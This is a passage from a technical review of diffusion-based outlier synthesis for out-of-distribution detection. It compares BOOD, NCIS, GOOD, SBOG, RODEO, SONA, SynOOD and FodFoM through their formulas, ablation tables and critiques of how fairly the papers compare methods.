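The prompts did better than the noise, even though the size of the noise was tuned and the prompts came from a single list. Isaac-Medina and Breckon attribute this to the prompted objects staying closer to the known class, whereas noise sometimes erased the object altogether. Even at the best noise setting, one bus still looked like a bus and one bottle was unrecognisable. This matches what Du and colleagues found when they added Gaussian noise to class names, and it suggests that a description can sometimes control the distance from a known class better than random noise.

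Neither kind of outlier helped this detector, since both did worse than the plain energy score. The experiment shows that moving from words to vectors brings no advantage on its own, so any advantage has to come from how a method chooses the vectors. It doesn't test DREAM-OOD itself, because it perturbed the class names directly, without an aligned image encoder.

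## Later ways of locating the boundary: BOOD, NCIS and GOOD

DREAM-OOD moves an embedding in a random direction to try to place it just outside the known classes. Three later methods replace the random move. BOOD follows a classifier's gradient, NCIS learns the shape of each class in the generator's input space, and GOOD guides the image during generation without changing the embedding.

### BOOD: counting the steps to another class

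BOOD keeps DREAM-OOD's image encoder, which training has aligned with the class names. The encoder doubles as a classifier, because an embedding belongs to whichever class name it has the largest dot product with. Liao and colleagues use this classifier to measure how close each training embedding is to the class boundary. Starting from an embedding $z$ with label $y$, they repeat

$$z^{(k+1)} = z^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{z}\,\ell\big(f(z^{(k)}), y\big)\right)$$

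until the predicted class changes or $k$ reaches 100. Here $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is its loss and $\alpha$ is 0.015. The sign function keeps only the direction of each coordinate of the gradient, so every coordinate moves by 0.015 in whichever direction raises the loss.

BOOD uses the number of steps as the distance to the boundary. It selects the 5% of embeddings that need the fewest steps, pushes each one across the boundary, and continues for $c = 2$ more steps. Stable Diffusion then generates an image using the resulting embedding in place of the class name. The search adds only a few minutes to DREAM-OOD's running time.

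On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 falls from DREAM-OOD's 40.31% to 10.67%, with the largest improvement on the house numbers in SVHN (from 58.75% to 5.42%). Accuracy on the known classes falls by about one percentage point. On ImageNet-100 the improvement is much smaller, from 38.76% to 35.37%, and results on SUN get slightly worse.

Liao and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on CIFAR-100:

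| Outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings near the boundary, not moved | 99.61 | 7.83 |
| Random embeddings, moved across | 44.26 | 89.79 |
| Embeddings near the boundary, moved across | 10.67 | 97.42 |

In the top row, most of the outliers are really ID images, so the detector learns to reject its own classes and its AUROC is far below chance. This result also bears on why DREAM-OOD's rival, interpolation between class names, improved detection even though it mostly generated ordinary members of known classes. If traces left by the generator or by shrinking the images were enough to explain that improvement, the unmoved embeddings should have produced it too.

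The difference between the other two rows is harder to explain because both sets of embeddings finish two steps beyond the boundary. Liao and colleagues say that embeddings near the boundary are more sensitive to perturbation. Another possible reason is that a random embedding usually needs more steps to cross the boundary, and so ends up farther from any real photograph.

### Whether a point between two classes is an outlier

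BOOD targets the boundary between classes, but a detector has to learn the boundary between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Liao and colleagues justify their choice by citing the POEM experiments, but in those experiments Ming and colleagues selected outliers near the ID/OOD boundary.

Whether a point between two known classes is an outlier depends on whether any training data lies there. None lies between hens and jellyfish, so a point halfway between them is an outlier. But a maple tree that crosses the boundary with oak trees, another CIFAR-100 class, may just become an oak. BOOD's selection rule makes this more likely, because the embeddings that need the fewest steps to cross a boundary will often come from pairs of classes that look alike.

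Liao and colleagues warn that a large $c$ may move the embedding into the region of another known class. They tried values from 0 to 5 and found that 2 worked best. Their example images gradually turn into another class or leave the known classes altogether as the number of steps increases.

The size of the steps suggests why most of BOOD's outliers seem to avoid this. A move of 0.015 in each of 768 coordinates has a length of

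$$0.015 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.42,$$

which is large next to an embedding of length 1. Three such steps in the same direction would turn the embedding by more than 50 degrees. BOOD's outliers therefore needn't lie close to the boundary they crossed.

They needn't lie close to the neighbouring class either. Suppose every pair of class names has a cosine of 0.5, and a hen photograph has cosines of 0.55 with "hen" and 0.45 with "jellyfish". Liao and colleagues report a temperature of 1, at which the classifier spreads its probability almost evenly over the hundred classes, so the gradient points away from "hen" and towards the average of all the names. Each step lowers the dot product with "hen" by about 0.23 and hardly changes the others. One step brings it to 0.32, which is enough to change the prediction to "jellyfish", and two more bring it to −0.15. The embedding is then much less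 similar to "hen" but no more similar to "jellyfish" than it was at the start.

This would also explain BOOD's advantage over random noise. Most of DREAM-OOD's noise is in directions unrelated to any class name. If the coordinates of the gradient are roughly Gaussian, about 64% of the squared length of a BOOD step lies along the gradient.

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* takes the opposite view of where outliers belong. In a two-dimensional projection of its features, its outliers gather on the far sides of two neighbouring classes, while those from VOS also fill the space between them. The paper argues that an ordinary classifier is confidently wrong on the far sides. This fits a softmax detector, whose confidence is already low between two classes. But BOOD trains with an energy score, and the energy between two classes can be low if both logits are fairly large, so outliers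 there may still be useful for training.

### NCIS: embeddings fitted to the generator

Doorenbos and colleagues see a mismatch between DREAM-OOD's encoder and the image generator, so they remove the encoder. For each training image, their method, NCIS (non-linear class-wise invariant sampling), searches for the vector with which Stable Diffusion best reproduces that image. It uses the loss from textual inversion, but applies it to one image instead of a few photographs of the same object. The search starts from the class name's embedding and stops after three rounds of optimisation, before the vector can move far.

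The procedure gives every training image a vector in the generator's input space. It also takes a lot of computation, about 13 hours on eight A100 graphics processors for CIFAR-100, although using only a fraction of the training images worked nearly as well.

The next task is to find the edge of each class among these vectors. A Gaussian fits a curved class badly. Suppose a class has five vectors in a plane, at (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which all lie on the curve $v = u^2$. A Gaussian fitted to them is centred at (0, 2), inside the curve where the class has no vectors, much as VOS puts its centre between two clusters.

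NCIS first straightens the class with a reversible map. Here the map $(u, v) \mapsto (u,\ v - u^2)$ sends all five vectors to the horizontal axis. The new second coordinate is zero for every member of the class, and Doorenbos and colleagues call it an invariant. The point (0, 2) keeps its second coordinate of 2, so it now stands out. To make an outlier, one can pick a point slightly off the axis, such as (1, 0.5), and reverse the map to get (1, 1.5), just above the curve.

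The real map is a neural network that takes the class as an extra input and chains many such shifts with rotations. Training pushes the invariants towards zero for all ID vectors. The network preserves volume, so it can't achieve this by shrinking everything to a point, because squeezing the data in one direction stretches it in another.

NCIS then fits a Gaussian to each straightened class, draws an unlikely point from it, reverses the map and gives the result to the generator. It adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the Gaussian's variance in every direction. This has little effect in directions where the class varies widely but a large effect along the invariants, so $\lambda$ controls how far outside the class the outliers fall.

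### What each part of NCIS contributes

NCIS has an average FPR95 of 33.89% on ImageNet-100, about five points better than DREAM-OOD, and 10.84% on CIFAR-100. Doorenbos and colleagues broke down the CIFAR-100 result using classifiers trained with 6,400 outliers each:

| Shrinking of the images | Sampling | Embeddings | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest pixel | NPOS | DREAM-OOD | 48.8 |
| Blended pixels | NPOS | DREAM-OOD | 33.5 |
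| Blended pixels | Straight-line invariants | DREAM-OOD | 29.5 |
| Blended pixels | Straight-line invariants | Fitted to the generator | 20.2 |
| Blended pixels | Non-linear map | Fitted to the generator | 18.6 |
| Either, at random | Non-linear map | Fitted to the generator | 12.8 |

The paper is named after the non-linear map, which lowers FPR95 by 1.6 points. Fitting the embeddings to the generator lowers it by 9.3 points. The two changes to how the images are shrunk together lower it by 21.1 points, more than half of the total improvement, and neither concerns where the outliers lie. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that detectors rely more on low-level image statistics than on meaning.

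On ImageNet-100, replacing the ResNet-34 classifier with a ConvNeXt, a larger and more modern network, lowered NCIS's FPR95 from 34.9% to 22.2%. That is more than twice the reduction from replacing DREAM-OOD's outliers with those of NCIS.

Varying $\lambda$ gave further evidence that outliers near the training data are useful. FPR95 improved as the outliers moved closer to the training data, until $\lambda$ reached about $10^{-6}$, and then got worse as they became too similar to it. Doorenbos and colleagues also found that FPR95 fell considerably as the number of outliers increased, roughly as a power of that number.

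NCIS's images are easier to recognise than DREAM-OOD's, which often look little like the class they came from. Examples include a boot with a leopard print, made from the class "leopard", and a hamster of green clay. Anyone could request either in a text prompt, but NCIS can produce them without someone having to think of them first, and it gives some control over how far they are from the class.

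### GOOD's case against moving embeddings

Gao and colleagues, whose method GOOD appeared in October 2025, think perturbing embeddings is the wrong approach. They argue that a small move in the text-conditioned space can change the image greatly and unpredictably, so the result is often either unrelated to the class or indistinguishable from it. They add that such moves change what the image shows but neglect other differences, such as style or the kind of scene.

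Their direct evidence is a set of example images, with no count of how often either problem occurs. Still, the complaint about control agrees with what Du and colleagues saw when they added Gaussian noise to class names, which tended to produce ordinary pictures or very distant ones. But DREAM-OOD's moves may not be small. Depending on how one reads its noise setting, they rotate the embedding by about 40 or 78 degrees, so a large change in the image would not be surprising.

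The complaint about style raises the question of what a detector should reject. A cartoon of a hen still shows a hen, and many users would want the classifier to label it as one. GOOD's samples for the CIFAR-100 class "mouse" include cartoons and abstract drawings of mice, which the classifier is then trained to treat as outliers. The standard test sets contain only unknown classes, so they can't show whether the classifier has become worse at recognising drawings of known ones. Style is also among the easiest things to specify in a prompt, but Gao and colleagues don't compare their method with prompting for "a cartoon of a hen".

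### Steering the denoising

GOOD begins with an ordinary prompt, such as "A high-quality image of the hen", and changes the picture during denoising. At each step $t$, the generator predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon$ in the current image $x_t$, which gives an estimate of the finished picture:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 0 when the image is nearly all noise and close to 1 when it is nearly finished. A classifier trained on the known classes receives $\hat x_0$ and computes a score $G$, either the energy or the k-NN distance to the training features. GOOD then takes the usual denoising step and adds two terms that raise the score:

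$$x_{t-1} = \mathrm{step}(x_t, \hat x_0) + \frac{\rho_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\nabla_{x_t} G(\hat x_0) + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\mu_t\nabla_{\hat x_0} G(\hat x_0)$$

The gradient with respect to $x_t$ passes back through the generator, while the other acts on the estimated picture directly. The settings $\rho_t$ and $\mu_t$ control their sizes, and $\alpha_t$ is $\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. Neither the generator nor the classifier needs retraining. (SynOOD also follows an energy gradient, but to edit real photographs.)

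The gradient of the energy is

$$\nabla_x E(x) = -\sum_k p_k\,\nabla_x f_k(x),$$

so it lowers each logit in proportion to that class's softmax probability. For the logits (8, 1, 0), 99.9% of the weight falls on the top class. With a picture of a hen, the gradient therefore wears away whatever the classifier uses to recognise hens. Heatmaps of GOOD's images show this happening at the comb, feathers and claws. Strong energy guidance distorts whole scenes, with surreal colours and unnatural materials. Guidance by k-NN distance keeps the picture more realistic but gives the animal unusual fur or an odd posture.

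Larger steps produce stranger images. Gao and colleagues combined 25 settings for the energy and seven for the k-NN distance, rather than looking for the best step size, to get outliers at many distances from the data. This gave 23,000 images, less than a quarter of DREAM-OOD's 100,000. Each image takes about 5.7 times as long to generate as an unguided one, so generation alone takes somewhat longer in total than DREAM-OOD's, but GOOD doesn't require aligning an image encoder.

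*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) argues that this kind of steering can push samples away from realistic images, and that this happens at lower guidance strengths in generators trained to predict noise than in others. GOOD uses Stable Diffusion v1.5, which predicts noise. In the formula for $\hat x_0$, when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01, any error in the predicted noise becomes about ten times as large in the estimated picture, which is used to compute the classifier's gradient. Unrealistic images may still be useful outliers, but a classifier can learn to reject them without learning anything about unfamiliar animals.

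### Where GOOD's 17.68% comes from

On ImageNet-100, GOOD has an average FPR95 of 17.68%, about half that of NCIS. Much of the difference comes from the score it uses at test time, as Gao and colleagues' own breakdown shows:

| Outliers | Score at test time | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Energy | 48.68 | 89.46 |
| Guided by energy | Energy | 32.23 | 92.29 |
| Guided by k-NN distance | Energy | 32.93 | 91.98 |
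| Both kinds | Energy | 30.82 | 92.81 |
| Both kinds | Combined | 17.70 | 96.28 |

Gao and colleagues say that removing either kind of guidance raises FPR95 from 17.70% to over 32%, but that comparison changes the detection score as well as the outliers. With the energy score throughout, adding one kind of guidance to the other improves the result by only one or two points.

NCIS's 33.89% should therefore be compared with GOOD's 30.82%. GOOD's outliers are still better by this measure, but only by three points, while the combined score improves the result by another 13 points.

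The combined score is a weighted average of the k-NN distance $D$ and the energy $\hat E$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$G(x) = w\,D(x) + (1-w)\,\hat E(x), \qquad w = 1 - e^{-a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{test}}\,\|\,q_{\text{ID}})}$$

The distribution $q_{\text{test}}$ describes the k-NN distances of the test images, and $q_{\text{ID}}$ describes those of held-out ID images. The further apart the two distributions are, the more weight the detector gives the k-NN distance. The detector therefore needs the whole test set before it can score any image in it.

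This is a large advantage on this test bed, where the k-NN distance works best for Textures and the energy score generally works better for scenes. Using whichever of the two scores does better on each OOD set lowers the average FPR95 of the plain classifier, trained without outliers, from 48.68% to 35.00%. That is slightly below BOOD's average and requires no generated images. A fairer comparison would also have used the combined score for DREAM-OOD, BOOD and NCIS.

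The weight would also behave differently once the detector is deployed, because most inputs are then usually ID. If a set of OOD images has a divergence of 2 from the ID data and $a$ is 1, the weight on the k-NN distance is 86%. If those images make up 1% of the inputs and the rest are ID, the divergence of the inputs as a whole is at most 0.02 and the weight is at most 2%. The detector would then rely almost entirely on the energy, even though the OOD images are the same.

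### Why a smaller generator did better on CIFAR-100

Gao and colleagues ran GOOD on CIFAR-100 with two generators, one producing images 512 pixels wide and the other 128:

| FPR95 on CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GOOD, 512 pixels | 19.37 | 65.85 | 18.82 | 0.81 | 23.47 | 25.66 |
| GOOD, 128 pixels | 6.65 | 54.92 | 6.09 | 0.07 | 29.79 | 19.50 |

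The smaller generator wins everywhere except on Textures, where fine detail probably helps. It also needs about a tenth of the computing power.

The classifier takes images 32 pixels wide, so the 512-pixel image has to shrink by a factor of 16 in each direction and the 128-pixel image by a factor of 4. Gao and colleagues attribute the result to the detail lost in shrinking and to the smaller model's better grasp of low-resolution structure. Shrinking also makes the guidance worse, because the classifier's gradient has to pass back through that step. Plain bilinear shrinking blends four neighbouring pixels into each new one. It would leave more than 98% of the pixels unused in the larger image and 75% in the smaller one, so the classifier would directly influence a far greater share of the smaller image.

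The result could also be due less to guidance than to the traces that shrinking leaves, which made a large difference in the NCIS experiments. The two generators are different models, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

Even 19.50% is much worse than BOOD's 10.67% and NCIS's 10.84%. Gao and colleagues include both methods in their ImageNet-100 table but not in their CIFAR-100 table. Their classifier also starts from a lower FPR95, 48.31% without outliers, compared with 80.19% for the energy score in the BOOD and NCIS comparisons.

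### SBOG: smaller moves and a check on the class

A method from September 2026 suggests that Gao and colleagues gave up on embeddings too early. Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, return to the text-aligned space with SBOG, or Sinkhorn boundary outlier generation. It scores an embedding $z$ by how poorly the training embeddings $z_i$ support it:

$$E(z) = -\varepsilon \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-d(z,\,z_i)/\varepsilon}\right)$$

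Here $d$ is a distance and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Close neighbours count for much more than distant ones, but every neighbour affects the score. If an embedding has 128 neighbours, all at a distance of 0.5, its score is 0.50. If one of them moves to 0.1, the score falls to 0.34, while the distance to the 100th neighbour stays at 0.5. SBOG is therefore less likely than NPOS or DREAM-OOD to place an outlier right beside an unusual but genuine training image.

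SBOG starts from the training embeddings with the highest scores and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.012 per coordinate, which rotates an embedding by only about 18 degrees. It accepts a candidate that scores higher than 95% of the class's training embeddings and still has a high enough cosine similarity with its class name. It then takes the accepted candidate with the highest score.

Sun and Liu examined the 250 top-ranked candidates with and without the check on the class name. The nearest training embedding was in the intended class for 82% of candidates with the check, but only 38% without it. Searching only for sparse regions therefore tends to lead from one known class towards another.

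These are the average FPR95 figures for the methods that generate images:

| Method | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DREAM-OOD | 38.76 | 40.31 |
| BOOD | 35.37 | 10.67 |
| NCIS | 33.89 | 10.84 |
| GOOD, best reported | 17.68 | 19.50 |
| SBOG | 15.33 | 12.44 |

SBOG has the lowest figure on ImageNet-100. A variant that trains the encoder more robustly lowers it to 14.75% but does slightly worse than the basic version on CIFAR-100. Sun and Liu leave BOOD and GOOD out of their ranking because neither has official public code, and their CIFAR-100 table omits NCIS.

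Part of SBOG's advantage may come from using more outliers. It accepts up to 10,000 per class, ten times as many as DREAM-OOD, and the NCIS experiments showed that more outliers help. For images, Sun and Liu compare their score with k-NN distance only on properties of the embeddings, such as their variety, and not on detection. They do compare detection performance for anomalies in time series, changing only the rule for generating outliers. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.432 with SBOG, 0.390 with k-NN distance and 0.340 with random outliers.

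BOOD and SBOG use nearly opposite rules. BOOD keeps moving an embedding until it leaves its class, whereas SBOG discards any candidate that is too far from its class name. Their results on CIFAR-100 are within two points of each other, so it is hard to attribute either result to finding the right boundary.

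## Editing real training images with prompts

Except in Dream-Box, the image generators described so far started from pure noise, so the prompt or embedding had to specify everything not left to chance. A prompt needs to specify less if the generator starts from a training photograph. To turn a photograph of a hen in a farmyard into an outlier, someone only needs to write "guinea fowl", because the photograph already supplies the yard, light, framing and resolution.

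Editing real training images answers part of Du and colleagues' argument against prompts, because nobody has to describe the whole outlier. It also makes the outliers less likely to differ in style from the training photographs. However, the prompt still contains no information about the classifier.

A common way to edit is to add some noise to the photograph and let the generator remove it under a new prompt. At noise level $t$, the photograph $x_0$ becomes

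$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25. The photograph keeps half its contrast, and the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.87, which is enough to hide the feathers. But the average over a block of 16 by 16 pixels has noise of only 0.05, so the broad layout survives. With more noise, the prompt determines more of the result and the photograph less.

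### RODEO: from "screw" to "nail" or "broken screw"

Mirzaei and colleagues designed RODEO to produce near and varied outliers, which their theorems favour. It first collects the 1,000 words nearest to each class name according to Word2Vec, a model that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. For "screw", one such word is "nail". RODEO then uses CLIP's text embeddings to discard any word that is closer to the class name than two ImageNet class names are to each other on average. It also adds 14 descriptions of damage, such as "a photo of a broken screw".

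Next, RODEO adds noise to a training photograph, stopping at a random point between 30% and 60% of the way to pure noise. (The paper's appendix puts the lower limit at zero, which would leave some photographs almost unchanged.) The generator is GLIDE, a text-to-image diffusion model that works directly on pixels. At each denoising step, CLIP steers the picture towards the new label $y'$:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_t + s\,\Sigma_t \nabla_{x_t} \cos\left(E_I(x_t), E_T(y')\right),\ \Sigma_t\right)$$

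Here $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the generator's usual mean and covariance, $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and $s$ sets the steering strength. Finally, RODEO discards any picture whose similarity to the original class name exceeds the average similarity between ImageNet photographs and wrong class names.

Both filters are strict if taken literally, because most pairs of ImageNet classes have as little in common as hens and jellyfish. Jiang and colleagues put the typical similarity of a mismatched image and text at about 0.1. A photograph of a guinea fowl matches "hen" much better than that, so the last filter would probably discard it. It would probably also discard most images of broken screws, which still look like screws.

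In RODEO, the text prompt specifies the new object or damage, while the layout and style come from the original photograph. RODEO uses CLIP to check whether the edited image has changed enough. It doesn't use the classifier that will later train on these images to generate them.

### Outlier sources compared under attack

RODEO is for detectors that must withstand adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image that fool a network but are too small for people to notice. During training, an algorithm shifts each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range (2/255 for larger images) to increase the loss as much as possible, and the classifier learns from the altered images. RODEO's outliers form an extra class, and the classifier's output for that class is the OOD score.

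Mirzaei and colleagues kept this training procedure and changed only the source of the outliers. They averaged AUROC over six datasets: CIFAR-10, handwritten digits, clothing, industrial parts (MVTec-AD), head CT scans and chest X-rays. Each cell gives the AUROC on unaltered images, then under attack.

| Outliers | Six datasets | CIFAR-10 | Head CT | MVTec-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet images | 76.6 / 36.5 | 87.3 / 69.3 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 64.6 / 0.0 |
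| DREAM-OOD | 62.4 / 22.7 | 58.2 / 24.7 | 69.9 / 1.2 | 55.0 / 12.7 |
| RODEO | 85.1 / 65.6 | 87.4 / 70.2 | 87.3 / 68.6 | 61.5 / 14.9 |

RODEO's average score is much higher, but on CIFAR-10 it hardly differs from using plain ImageNet images as outliers. On CIFAR-100 the two methods score the same on unaltered images, and ImageNet is three points better under attack. RODEO's advantage comes mostly from scans, X-rays and digits, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Editing an actual scan gives the outliers a style that a photograph collection or a general-purpose generator wouldn't provide.

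DREAM-OOD may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison because its encoder learns by telling class names apart, and the comparison used only one known class at a time. With a single name, the softmax probability is always 1 and the loss is always 0, so the encoder would learn nothing.

A longer version of the comparison covers nine datasets and includes Stable Diffusion images made from prompts alone. These prompted outliers average 60.1% on unaltered images and 22.8% under attack, compared with 59.6% and 19.2% for DREAM-OOD, so sampled embeddings had no advantage over text prompts here. The result warrants some caution because there is only one known class and because three of the prompt figures are identical to those for a GAN-based method in another of the paper's tables.

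On MVTec-AD, RODEO's outliers work less well than ImageNet images without an attack, although its prompts describe the kind of damage in the test. PatchCore, which compares small patches of a picture with patches from undamaged parts, reaches 99.6% without an attack but only 6.5% under one. RODEO adds noise to the whole photograph, while a real scratch may cover only a few pixels, so the classifier can recognise the outliers by changes elsewhere and never learn to look for scratches. The last filter may also have removed most of the images of damaged parts.

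The rankings might change under ordinary training. Without adversarial training, RODEO's AUROC on unaltered images rises from 87.4% to 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.3% to 96.1% on head CT scans, but its AUROC under attack falls to zero. These figures cover only RODEO's own outliers, so they don't show whether the rankings would change.

Mirzaei and colleagues also scored the outlier sets on a combined measure of nearness and variety. Blends of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures scored 3.34 and plain ImageNet pictures 3.21, but the blends produced a much worse detector. The measure doesn't account for whether the images are OOD, which may be why the blends scored so high.

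### SONA: changing the object and keeping its surroundings

Noise over the whole picture alters the farmyard as well as the hen. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to confine the change to the object. Their method, SONA, finds the object by comparing the generator's noise prediction with and without a class name $c$:

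$$\psi(z_t, c) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy image in the generator's compressed form. SONA treats regions where this difference is large as semantic, because the name affects what the generator draws there. It treats regions where the difference is smallest as nuisance regions, which are incidental to the class.

SONA starts from a photograph with a random amount of noise and guides the denoising with the old class name and a new one:

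$$\Delta = -M_S^{\text{old}}\,\psi_{\text{old}} + M_N^{\text{old}}\,\psi_{\text{old}} + M_S^{\text{new}}\left(1-M_N^{\text{old}}\right)\psi_{\text{new}}$$

The masks $M_S$ and $M_N$ equal 1 in the semantic and nuisance regions, respectively, and 0 elsewhere. The terms, from left to right, remove the old object, preserve its surroundings and add the new object.

Suppose SONA is turning a barn into an airliner. At a point on the barn, $\psi$ is 0.9 for "barn" and 0.5 for "airliner", both large enough to count as semantic, so the guidance there is −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4. At a point in the grass, which is a nuisance region for "barn", the values are 0.02 and 0.6. The mask blocks the 0.6 for "airliner", leaving guidance of 0.02 towards the original scene. The words therefore specify what to remove and what to add, while the generator's predictions locate the object and the photograph supplies the rest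 of the image.

Yoon and colleagues tested SONA with 200 ImageNet classes as the known classes. The near-OOD sets were SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain objects similar to ImageNet's but from other classes. The new names came from the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes, and one baseline trained on real photographs of those classes.

| Outliers | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (energy score) | 82.50 | 90.86 |
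| Real photographs of the other 800 classes | 84.84 | 89.02 |
| DREAM-OOD | 80.62 | 92.29 |
| SONA, uniform loss only | 87.19 | 94.52 |
| SONA, full loss | 88.38 | 95.87 |

The full loss also penalizes the network for giving a photograph and its edited version related features. Even without this penalty, editing training photographs with the names of 800 classes as prompts produced outliers that worked better than real photographs of those classes.

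DREAM-OOD helps on far-OOD inputs but makes near-OOD detection worse than using no outliers. This conflicts with the method's aim of generating outliers at the edge of the training data. Du and colleagues could not have found the problem with their test sets of plants, scenes and textures. The result is consistent with the calculation that DREAM-OOD's noise may move an embedding far from where it started.

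Most of SONA's benefit depends on preserving the surroundings in the original photograph. Guidance applied to the whole picture gave a near-OOD AUROC of 82.85%, hardly better than training without outliers. Removing the old object and adding a new one outside the nuisance regions raised it to 84.56%, and adding the term that preserves the surroundings raised it to 88.38%. Four general-purpose image editors gave AUROCs between 82.67% and 84.11%.

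The choice of new words mattered much less. Random names from the 800 classes and the names closest to the known classes both gave 88.38%, the most distant names gave 87.31%, and text from LAION, a large web collection, gave 87.33%. SONA users apparently don't need a perfect description of an outlier, because a mediocre one lowers the score by only about a point.

SONA's images are hard to detect. When Yoon and colleagues used them as test inputs, the energy score's AUROC was 67.8%, compared with 79.8% on SSB-hard. However, the noise level can be so low that the edit barely changes the image, so some of these images may still show their original class.

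The gains also shrink on some harder tests. With some North American bird species as the known classes and other species as OOD, SONA reached 77.5% to 79.3%, two to four points higher than scoring by the largest softmax probability. On CIFAR-100, its near-OOD AUROC was 84.07%, against 83.34% for the k-NN score, which needs no outliers.

Keeping the style of the photographs should at least stop the classifier from learning to reject unusual styles, which is the risk with GOOD's cartoon mice. Yoon and colleagues tested this by adding drawings and degraded photographs of the known classes to the ID test data. SONA had the best near-OOD result at only 58.2%, compared with 54.4% for the largest softmax probability and 51.3% for DREAM-OOD.

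### SynOOD: a classifier adjusts the edit

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes SynOOD, a method that, unlike RODEO and SONA, uses a classifier's boundary to decide how far to change a photograph. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, supplies the words for the prompts automatically by listing everything in a training photograph except its main subject. For a photograph of a panda, the list might include bamboo, a tourist, a leaf and a railing.

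The list becomes the prompt for an inpainting model, a version of Stable Diffusion that repaints the part of a picture covered by a mask. SynOOD's mask covers the whole picture, but the model adds only part of the usual noise, so the general appearance survives while background objects replace the panda. A ResNet-50 classifier then computes the energy $E$ of the result, and SynOOD adjusts the starting noise to raise it:

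$$\epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon + \eta\,\nabla_{z_0} E$$

Here $z_0$ is the finished picture in compressed form, and $\eta$ is a step size of 10. An exact gradient would have to pass back through every denoising step. SynOOD takes a shortcut by applying the gradient for the finished picture directly to the noise, and it repeats the process three times. (The loss as printed has the opposite sign and would make the picture look more familiar to the classifier, presumably by mistake.)

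The words therefore specify the replacement objects, the photograph provides the scene, and the classifier influences how foreign the result becomes. The classifier adds guidance that a prompt lacks, but as in DREAM-OOD, the network that guides the outliers isn't the final detector, which here is CLIP.

Li and colleagues tune CLIP on 50,000 of these pictures and the photographs they came from. They pair each picture with whichever of NegLabel's distant outlier names CLIP scores as the best match. Training adjusts a small layer after the image encoder and, separately, the embeddings of about half the outlier names.

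| ImageNet-1K | Usual four OOD sets: FPR95 | Near-OOD: AUROC / FPR95 | Far-OOD: AUROC / FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NegLabel | 25.40 | 75.47 / 74.74 | 94.30 / 25.73 |
| SynOOD | 14.27 | 77.55 / 71.68 | 96.21 / 17.11 |

SynOOD is designed to produce near-boundary outliers, but it lowers FPR95 by only three points on near-OOD inputs and by nearly nine on far-OOD inputs. The best baseline that trains on all of ImageNet has a near-OOD AUROC of 82.16% without synthetic outliers, though it uses 1.2 million images compared with SynOOD's 50,000.

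The improvement on the usual four sets is uneven too. FPR95 falls from 35.59% to 12.12% on Places and from 43.56% to 22.94% on Textures, but hardly changes on SUN (from 20.53% to 20.46%). Places and SUN both consist of scenes, so outliers made from background objects, which might well help CLIP recognise scenes, don't explain the difference between them.

Li and colleagues also trained on images made from text alone, using the outlier names as prompts:

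| Images used to tune CLIP | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (NegLabel) | 25.40 | 94.21 |
| Generated from outlier names | 21.93 | 95.01 |
| Edited from training photographs | 14.27 | 97.01 |

The text-only images achieve about 31% of the reduction in FPR95. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the photographs, because the words and the use of a gradient also differ. The outlier names were chosen for being unlike the known classes, whereas the edited images used objects that really appear beside a known class. A fairer test would have used "bamboo" as a text-only prompt and included edited images made without a gradient.

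Background objects are also risky, because LLaVA leaves out only the main subject. It might output "plate" for a photograph of a cheeseburger, and "plate" is also an ImageNet-1K class. Li and colleagues show one outlier that is a cheeseburger with its components laid out separately, which some people would still call a cheeseburger.

### FodFoM: captions and blurred photographs

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *FodFoM*, use training photographs in two ways, and only one of them preserves any pixels. In the other, an image-captioning model describes each photograph, and CLIP's text encoder turns the class name and caption into an embedding $t$. For each class, FodFoM selects the 20% to 30% of embeddings least similar to the class mean $\mu_c$ and pushes them outwards:

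$$t^{o} = t + \gamma\,\frac{t-\mu_c}{\lVert t-\mu_c\rVert}$$

Stable Diffusion then draws a picture from $t^o$.

The step length $\gamma$ is at most 0.00009 on ImageNet-100. This rotates an embedding of length 1 by at most about 0.005 degrees, so the generator should draw practically the same picture as it would from the original caption. Chen and colleagues plot the new embeddings for one class and show that they are less similar to the class mean than most real captions are. But this would be true without any push, because FodFoM starts from the captions least similar to that mean.

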